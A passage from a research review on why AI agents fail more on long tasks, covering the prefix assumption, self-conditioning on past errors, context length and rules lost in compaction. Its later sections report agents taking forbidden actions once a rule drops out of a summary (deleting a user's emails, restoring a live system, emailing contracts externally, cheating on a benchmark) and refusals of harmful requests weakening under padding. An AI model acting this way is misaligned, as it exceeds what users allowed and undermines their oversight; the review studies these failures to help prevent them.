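The method requires that runs of a task be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks be the same at every length. Even then, the result describes risk within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

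Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. The 64% could arise in two ways. The agent may complete the first ten steps in 90% of runs and the last ten in 71% of those, so the hazard rises during a run. Or it may complete each half 80% of the time, so the hazard is the same in both halves but higher from the start than in the ten-step tasks. Checking whether each run is still correct at step 10 would distinguish the two cases, because the rate would be 90% in the first and 80% in the second. Final results alone would not distinguish them, however many times the agent repeats each task.

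Zhao proved in general that whenever an agent's chance of completing the whole task falls as the task gets longer, some model satisfies the prefix assumption and matches every final result. Final results can contradict the assumption in special cases, such as when a longer version of a task has a higher success rate. The more likely violation is that the early steps are harder in a longer task, but final results can't reveal this because it only makes the success rate fall more steeply.

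This is a strong assumption for METR's tasks. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit of work, so it would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An eight-hour task of this kind may involve a larger codebase or longer instructions than a one-hour task, and the agent has to deal with them from its first step.

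### Zhao's experiments with arithmetic chains

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task where every step has a known correct answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. Starting from 2, for example, it might multiply by 3 and add 1 to get 7, then multiply by 1 and add 2 to get 9. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from how the task continued.

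The pilot ran Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on 100 chains, 8 times per chain at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48, although the arithmetic in those steps was identical. Accuracy was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and equal for 18. If length made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

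The prefix assumption also failed in each of the three later experiments, which were all preregistered and used new chains. Two used Qwen3-8B again, and the gap between the short and long versions ranged from 9.5 to 14.0 percentage points. The last used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which did so well on short chains that Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in the longer task, and it did worse in the longer task on 85 of the 100 chains. In 69 of the 800 long runs, it gave no readable answer, which counted as a failure. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would have been at least 22.8 points.

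With Qwen3-8B, the position of the extra errors depended on the sampling settings. At the recommended settings, accuracy after six steps was almost the same whether the task ended at step 24 or continued to step 48, and most of the gap appeared between steps 19 and 24. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 of the shorter task, compared with 13.4% in the same steps of the longer one. With more random sampling, a gap of 2.1 percentage points had already appeared by step 6.

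In a longer task, the prompt requests more steps and contains longer lists. Zhao separated these effects by giving some runs the long lists but adding a sentence that asked for only the first half of the values. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off accuracy on the shared steps. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
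|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer input accounted for most of the effect in both models, with 54% for gpt-oss-20b and more than 100% for Qwen3-8B, where the added sentence offset some of the loss. The lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than in most experiments on long contexts. They also made the model write 1.42 times as much, so the extra errors may come from finding entries in a longer list, from the longer reasoning or from both. Asking for more steps had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B in this experiment, but it clearly reduced gpt-oss-20b's performance.

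Zhao also tested whether risk rises within a run of fixed length, a test that doesn't require the prefix assumption. If the second half of a chain adds no more risk than the first, the chance of completing the whole chain is at least the square of the chance of completing the first half. In the pilot's 48-step runs, the completion rate was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum on average, and in gpt-oss-20b's 96-step runs it was 13.2 points below. For at least some chains, risk accumulated faster in the second half, the opposite of the decline that Ord inferred for agents.

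Splitting the task removed most of the extra errors. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and also left out the model's earlier reasoning, so Zhao could not tell which change reduced the errors. In practice, someone would have to verify the intermediate value before splitting a task this way.

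These chains are much simpler than an agent's work. The model writes one answer, takes no actions and gets no error messages that might help it recover. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail even when the shared steps are identical and only a short stretch of input is added, but they do not show how large the violation is in METR's tasks.

### METR's data under Zhao's assumptions

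Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's published results, which include tens of thousands of runs on the old suite of 170 tasks and the newer one of 228. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for k was entirely below 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. Many leading models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes) had intervals entirely above 1, which would mean a rising hazard; the table gives the counts.

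| Data used | Old suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row addresses a possible bias from runs that METR launches together. These runs may share a technical fault, which could make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Under this method, that agreement would look like a rising hazard. Pairs from different batches avoid the problem, but only five leading models had enough of them in the newer suite. The last row is the most serious challenge to the result, because the evidence for rising hazards in the newer suite disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing.

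All of these estimates assume that runs are independent, that the mix of difficulty does not change with task length, and that average success follows a log-logistic curve. They are evidence about what happens during a task only if the prefix assumption also holds, and it failed in all of Zhao's experiments, in the direction that makes k look too high. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, the shape estimated from final results was 7.45, while the shape estimated from the steps within the 48-step runs was 4.20.

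METR's data therefore fit two explanations. Leading agents' risk of failure may rise as they work through a task, or longer tasks may be harder throughout, with difficulty growing faster than the time humans need to complete them. A supervisor would watch the later steps more closely under the first explanation, but the early steps of a long task also need attention under the second. The data also don't rule out a constant or falling risk within a task, since the conditions Zhao's estimates depend on may not hold.

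Evaluators could make the prefix assumption testable with little extra work. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance, and include tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. Evaluators don't need to run each task at both lengths. When Zhao split the chains at random and used only one length for each, the difference was still statistically significant in all 200 splits in one experiment and in 76% of them in another.

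## Experiments that vary past errors and context length

A step late in a run can be harder than the same step early on because the context is longer and may contain the model's own mistakes. The step may also depend on something the agent saw a hundred steps earlier, and the agent has more finished work to spoil. In 36% of its attempts in *LEAF* (2026), a test of language models that control robots, Opus 5.5 later undid a step it had already completed, for example by knocking a placed block off its mark while closing a lid.

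Real runs mix the effects of past errors and length, so separating them requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Zhao's arithmetic chains kept the steps identical and showed that a longer task can lower accuracy on them, but the experiment did not control the number of errors in the models' history.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If the first word is worth 46 and the second −64, the correct replies are 46 and −18. Because the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed and the user's words provide the plan, the task tests only execution (carrying out known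 steps in order).

A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. An old mistake therefore doesn't lower the score of later turns, so if accuracy per turn falls, the model is making new errors more often.

The experiment covered four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma3, with 100 runs each. All but the smallest model of each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy per turn then declined, and within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have completed 15 turns without an error in 86% of runs.

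The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added them, with no running total to maintain. Their accuracy slipped slowly when they kept a running total of numbers the user gave them directly, and fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Rewriting the model's past answers

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, a decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the context. The number of turns is the same in each test, so if accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors are causing the further drop.

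The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, even with a fully correct history. They also did worse the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues named self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long contexts well but were still affected by past errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as the experimenters added errors. One possible reason is that language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way. This lets them learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so they may treat a history full of wrong sums as examples to follow. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, including bad ones. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

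Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The chat history also leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn, and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still got worse after histories with more errors, but the experimenters had to write artificial reasoning to go with the false answers, which makes this result harder to interpret.

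A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, also helped. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer as the window got smaller. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

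The running sum leaves out most of what makes an agent's work difficult. The model doesn't choose between actions, the plan can't be wrong, and there are no error messages. Sinha and colleagues therefore searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. An agent that doesn't know how to do a task will also repeat its mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how many failures were caused by past errors.

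### Old errors carried forward

An error in the context can also do damage without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

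At the first suitable record from step 100 on, Serval added 10 to the count the model had just written. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used, the uncorrected counts would be correct because each is one more than the last, even though the final count would be wrong by 10.

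*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes as evidence of a rising hazard. But the steps depended on one another, and the models rarely recovered from an error. Accuracy would therefore fall during a run even at a constant hazard, because more steps would inherit an earlier mistake.

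Serval's unaltered runs show that new errors can become more frequent without self-conditioning. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors on the current record's code and sum stayed roughly level, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. But the hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, at least partly because there was more to remember. Codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in the run. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, gaps too long to occur near the start, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats.

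### Agents with an environment

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect of past errors on an agent that acts and gets results back. They ran Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, paused it a quarter of the way or halfway through a run, and added one to three turns to its history. The added turns contained either invalid actions and the resulting error messages, or neutral text with the same number of tokens. The simulated household and the number of actions left were the same in both versions. The table shows how much each addition changed the success rate, in percentage points.

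| Turns added | Errors, at a quarter | Neutral text, at a quarter | Errors, at half | Neutral text, at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Errors did more harm than neutral text in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. This is evidence of self-conditioning in a more realistic task, but the effect is modest. With three turns added, neutral text alone caused about two-thirds of the loss.

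The effect looks much larger in unedited runs. Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of the text. Difficult tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so this gap can't show how much harm the error text did.

The errors added in this experiment left the household unchanged, whereas many real mistakes alter the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused runs after an agent entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They then had a newer model, either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over from the same state with one of four versions of the history. They measured the share of the next two or three unsolved squares that held the right value at the end.

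| History given to the model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as though the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |

Removing the error from the history made the results worse in the grid, whereas it improved them in the running sum. The running total exists only in the chat history, so correcting the text also corrects the total. The grid still contained the wrong value, which the rewritten history hid. The benefit of the truthful note is less surprising, since it gave the model an answer, and most of the improvement was on the square that the note named.

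Such mismatches also arise without an experimenter introducing them. Agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as successfully entered. An agent that trusts its own history would see no reason to return to these squares.

A record of failure can also be useful because it contains clues to the cause. In *LEAF*, robots that retried a task after a failed attempt recovered more often if the model kept the history of that attempt. Finding the hidden cause of the failure was the main difficulty for the strongest models. This result is consistent with self-conditioning, because *LEAF* compared keeping the history with deleting it and did not test a history in which the earlier attempt had gone well. But it does show that deleting every trace of an error is a poor general remedy.

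These experiments on newer models did not repeat the running-sum task with different rates of past error, so the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning is still based on the Qwen3 models.

### The effect of length

Early research on long contexts tested whether a model can find a fact in a long text. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answered well when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input and poorly when it was in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that large models usually do better with the most recent text than with the opening. Since an agent's instructions are normally at the opening, a separate question is whether it will still follow them late in a run.

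The dip in accuracy when retrieving facts from the middle of a long text has shrunk in some newer models. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made the model Hunyuan-A13B noticeably better at retrieving facts from the middle. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no dip in a Claude model even when the text filled 97.5% of its context window. Each question in that test identified a single fact by drug, target and assay, which is probably easier than finding a passage that is merely relevant.

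Longer inputs lowered performance in 2025 work by Du and colleagues, cited by Serval, even when models retrieved the relevant information perfectly and even when the added text was blank space. In the ledger task, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, which made the prompt at step 100 about 14% longer. The count, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs, but errors on the current record did not clearly change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far, meant to help the model spot repeats, also made the count fail in every run. Extra text may therefore do the most damage to information that a model has to carry from step to step.

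Shortening an agent's context helps only if the deleted text is no longer needed. Mittal compared full histories with shortened ones that kept recent turns and a record of the current state. Success fell faster with task length with the shortened histories. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context. The comparison can't establish this, because shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, which the model may have needed.

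*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) shows that the effect of removing a model's history depends on the task. In BabyAI, a grid world where the current view mostly determines the next move, removing the history raised a Gemma model's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.9%. In situations that required remembering an earlier observation, accuracy collapsed without the history.

Agents on long tasks often can't keep everything in context. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on one software benchmark. Scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, but this has drawbacks. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), agents with less room for context passed fewer tasks, took more steps, and were less consistent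 across repeated attempts at the same task.

Poor summaries can make an agent redo its own work. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a configuration error caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated tasks they had already completed, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. Someone looking only at run length might have thought the agents were working more thoroughly.

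### HORIZON and longer agent tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied task length using their benchmark HORIZON, which contains tasks on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robot arms. They lengthened the operating system and database tasks by inserting extra required steps, such as a permission check, and the website and robot tasks by combining separate tasks into one. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 36.3% succeeded.

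Success fell abruptly with length in all four domains. Web agents failed after very small extensions, while agents in operating systems and databases tolerated larger ones. The robot tasks, for which the paper gives exact figures, had one of the steepest declines.

| Robot tasks | Shortest | Second level | Third level | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
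| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

If the second level required two independent tasks, each of which GPT-5-mini could complete 92.6% of the time, the model should have succeeded about 86% of the time. It succeeded less than half that often. Self-conditioning on failed actions can't explain the gap, because the model wrote its entire plan before the robot moved, so its context contained no results from failed actions.

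The more likely explanation is that longer tasks in HORIZON are also harder. Combining tasks forces an agent to coordinate them, for example by keeping one arm movement from disturbing a block it placed earlier. The inserted steps can also add conditions and subgoals to the plan. HORIZON therefore shows that performance falls as tasks grow longer and more complex, but not how much of the drop comes from length alone. GPT-5-mini's baseline is also inflated on websites and in operating systems, because Wang, Bai and colleagues built those longer tasks from ones it had already solved.

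They also conclude that planning and memory problems become dominant as length increases. But they publish breakdowns by domain and by model, which don't show such a shift. Planning errors were the most common failure for both models, at 64.9% for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Memory limitations accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude's second most common problem was misreading its environment or failing to cope with it. Some captions attribute the same numbers of runs to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the differences between models should be treated with particular caution.

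A language model assigned these labels. On a trial set of 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human experts was lower, at 0.61. The label closest to self-conditioning, "history error accumulation", applied to 0.1% of failures in operating systems and to none in the other domains. This is far below the 20% to 48% that Sinha and colleagues estimated on other benchmarks. Definitions probably explain part of the difference, since an agent that repeats a bad plan could count as either a planning error or an accumulation of past errors.

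Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a 3D world in which one event leads to the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both running in the Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high when a task had 13 steps as when it had only a few. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in another scaffold, Codex CLI, so the effect of length depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. As in HORIZON, the longer tasks were also more complex, because every added stage had to fit physically with the ones before it.

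## Experiments on whether safety rules survive long contexts

An agent's context also holds the rules it is supposed to follow, such as an instruction to ask before deleting anything. As a run gets longer, a rule can lose its effect through dilution, where it stays in the context but influences the model less as other text accumulates. It can also be lost through deletion, usually because the scaffold has compacted the context into a summary that leaves it out.

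Dilution should make violations gradually more common, while deletion should leave the violation rate unchanged until a compaction drops the rule, at which point the rate should jump. A supervisor worried about dilution would watch more closely as a run gets longer, but with deletion the most dangerous steps are those just after a compaction.

Models also refuse some requests because of their training, without any written rule. Compaction can't delete that training, but a long context may still change how often a model refuses.

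### Refusals after up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured refusals with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that take several tool calls to carry out. The tools only simulate services such as web search and social media. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to call and spells out every step, so any failure was more likely to come from the context than the task. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and ran harmless tasks the same way for comparison.

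With random tokens placed after the task as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the padding grew, but the paper is inconsistent about how much less. According to the abstract, the rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but the results section says it fell by half, which would be to about 40%.

Both agents also got worse at harmless tasks as the context grew, so the changes in their refusal rates did not simply make them safer or more dangerous. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, so it was refusing fewer harmful requests when it could hardly carry out any request. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than at 200,000, although its performance had continued to deteriorate.

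Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task among random tokens may reply that it can't help, and the language model that labelled the responses could count that reply as a refusal. Refusals caused by confusion are poor protection because they may disappear when the prompt is clearer.

The other two models were steadier. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate at every padding length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this test. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the text approached the limit of the model's context window, and then jumped.

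For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Padding before the task leaves the instructions right next to the agent's first action, but padding after the task separates them by up to 200,000 tokens. Instructions given at the start of a long run end up similarly far from the current step.

A small share of refusals came after the agent had already called at least one tool. Long contexts increased this share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses to post a harmful message at step 4 may have gathered the material for it in steps 1 to 3, but it would still count as safe in a refusal rate measured over whole runs.

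### Rules that stay in the context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested written rules that remained in the context throughout. In a scripted session about a failed cache connection, the model read a file containing eight rules at turn 2. Three required every response to include an opening label, a closing label and the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

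The study covered 12 models and 4,416 sessions but recorded rule-by-rule results for only four models. The table shows how often these four obeyed the ban on bullet points.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

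Mistral and Qwen included the incident number every time, even in reports full of forbidden bullet points. Gemma had only two violations in 363 sessions, and Gamage could not establish why it had so few.

The evidence is narrower than the title's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also used more code blocks as sessions got longer, but otherwise the four models obeyed the remaining prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. Compliance with some requirements was unreliable from the start. For example, Qwen included the closing label in fewer than half of its reports. All eight rules concern style, and nobody yet knows whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade in the same way.

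Dilution would explain the gradual decline, but so would self-conditioning. Once a model has written a bulleted list, the list stays in its context as an example to follow, and each response that opens with the right label makes the next more likely to open with it too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some sessions also contained descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. If the amount of text weakened a rule, these descriptions should have lowered compliance at every depth. For Mistral, they lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no consistent difference from turn 10 on. For Qwen, compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5. In two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length reduced compliance much less than the cloud-computing descriptions did, so the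 content of the added text mattered as well as its length.

### What a summary leaves out

In most scaffolds, the agent's own model writes the summary during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the context window is 90% to 95% full, whereas *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact well before the context is full.

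An agent can keep working from a summary that leaves out a prohibition, but not from one that leaves out the goal or the progress so far. Salle and colleagues examined summaries from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

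The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth. A rule that disappears from one summary is unlikely to return in the next, because the model writes each summary from the previous one. But part of the rise may be a selection effect. The GPT models compacted more often than Claude and dropped more rules from the start, so they carry more weight in the later averages.

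Real users' instructions fared better. In 44 coding sessions, 81% of the 269 instructions survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Task scores may not reveal these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored similarly whether the scaffold compacted the context rarely or often. An agent can recover most facts about its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule from the user may exist only in the context.

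### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break the rules that their summaries omit. Each scenario states a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy allows only internal recipients. A program then checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran seven models through nine scenarios, three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

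With the rule in the full context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate was 47% when the agent had never received a rule. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow those norms without being told to, so losing the written rule matters less.

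For 81 of the compacted runs, three language models voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it did and in 40% of the 63 where it did not. To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it.

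GLM-5.1 also committed no violations with the full, uncompacted history. This rules out dilution as the explanation in these runs, but the history was only 5,900 tokens long. In the padding experiment, some agents began to deteriorate only after 50,000 tokens or more, so dilution could still matter in longer runs.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows violation rates on the company policies, with 15 runs in each cell.

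| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main experiment came mostly from the summaries it wrote. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke rules about half the time. An evaluation of the agent alone could therefore miss this risk if the scaffold uses a different, perhaps cheaper, model for compaction.

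The violation rate depends heavily on the length of the summaries. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%, though few real summaries are that short. But the problem also appeared with LangMem, an existing software library for managing agents' memory. With its summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 95%.

### Controlling whether the rule survives

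Chen's main experiment let the summarizing model decide what to keep, but in *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) decided this themselves. They did 1,800 runs with five models on simulated office and technical tasks, varying whether the context still contained the rule and whether the agent had a tool it could use to break the rule. Every task was legitimate and could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agent took an unauthorized action in the first six types of task, with 300 runs in each cell.

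| | No tool that could break the rule | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 55% |

Losing a rule does no immediate harm if the agent has no means of breaking it. In a real run, the violation may come many steps after the compaction that removed the rule, when a suitable tool or opportunity appears. An annotator who looks only at the harmful action would place the failure too late.

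Ying and colleagues then compared three versions of the context in four other types of task, with 100 runs of each version. Agents never broke the rule when they had the full context or a summary that included the rule. When the summary omitted it, they broke it in 87% of runs.

One of these tasks concerned a failed software update. The operator told the agent to prepare a plan for restoring the previous version, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, and the model hy4-preview asked the release owner for permission when its summary included the rule, but restored the old version on the live system when the summary omitted it.

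The summary in this example also changed the assignment from preparing a plan to recovering the live system. Both summaries stated the same broad objective, so this change can't explain the difference between them. But an agent whose summary still asked only for a plan might have been less likely to act, in which case the 87% overstates the effect of losing the rule alone. Ying and colleagues had also tried ten types of task without the rule, with an average violation rate of 62%, and these four had some of the highest rates.

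Restoring the rule reduced violations to zero in all ten of those task types, but it does not guarantee that agents will comply. The 9% in the table comes from agents that still had the rule in their context.

### Sudden jumps that look gradual

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed violations before and after compaction in the same sessions. They based the experiment on a February 2026 incident in which an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The scaffold compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

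In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). The instruction was missing from the summary in the other 75, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). The message to continue may have contributed to the overall rise, since the agent could have mistaken it for permission, but the gap between the two groups points to the loss of the instruction as a cause.

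Even if violations jump in each run, the average over many runs can rise smoothly. Suppose every compaction has a 30% chance of dropping a rule that is still present. The rule would be missing in 30% of runs after one compaction, 51% after two, 66% after three and 76% after four. If different runs also compact at different steps, a graph of violations against step number would rise gradually, much as it would under dilution. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

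Researchers can tell dilution from deletion by lining up runs at the compaction step instead of the first step and checking whether each summary contains the rule. If violations increase while the rule is still present, that would be evidence of dilution, although self-conditioning could produce the same pattern. If they increase only after the rule disappears, deletion is the better explanation.

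Some violations fit neither account. On ProgramBench, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so a deleted rule can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may even lead to its deletion, because an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to keep rules out of compaction. Chen tested pinning, in which the scaffold stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every summary. Violations fell to 0% in all seven models, and pinning added only about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted context.

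Rules in the system message, where an operator puts standing instructions, also survived, because many scaffolds exempt that message from compaction. But rules often reach an agent in other ways, and compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. In the main scenarios, where the rule appeared at the beginning, keeping the oldest turn of the conversation worked as well as pinning. However, it would not protect an instruction that a user adds halfway through.

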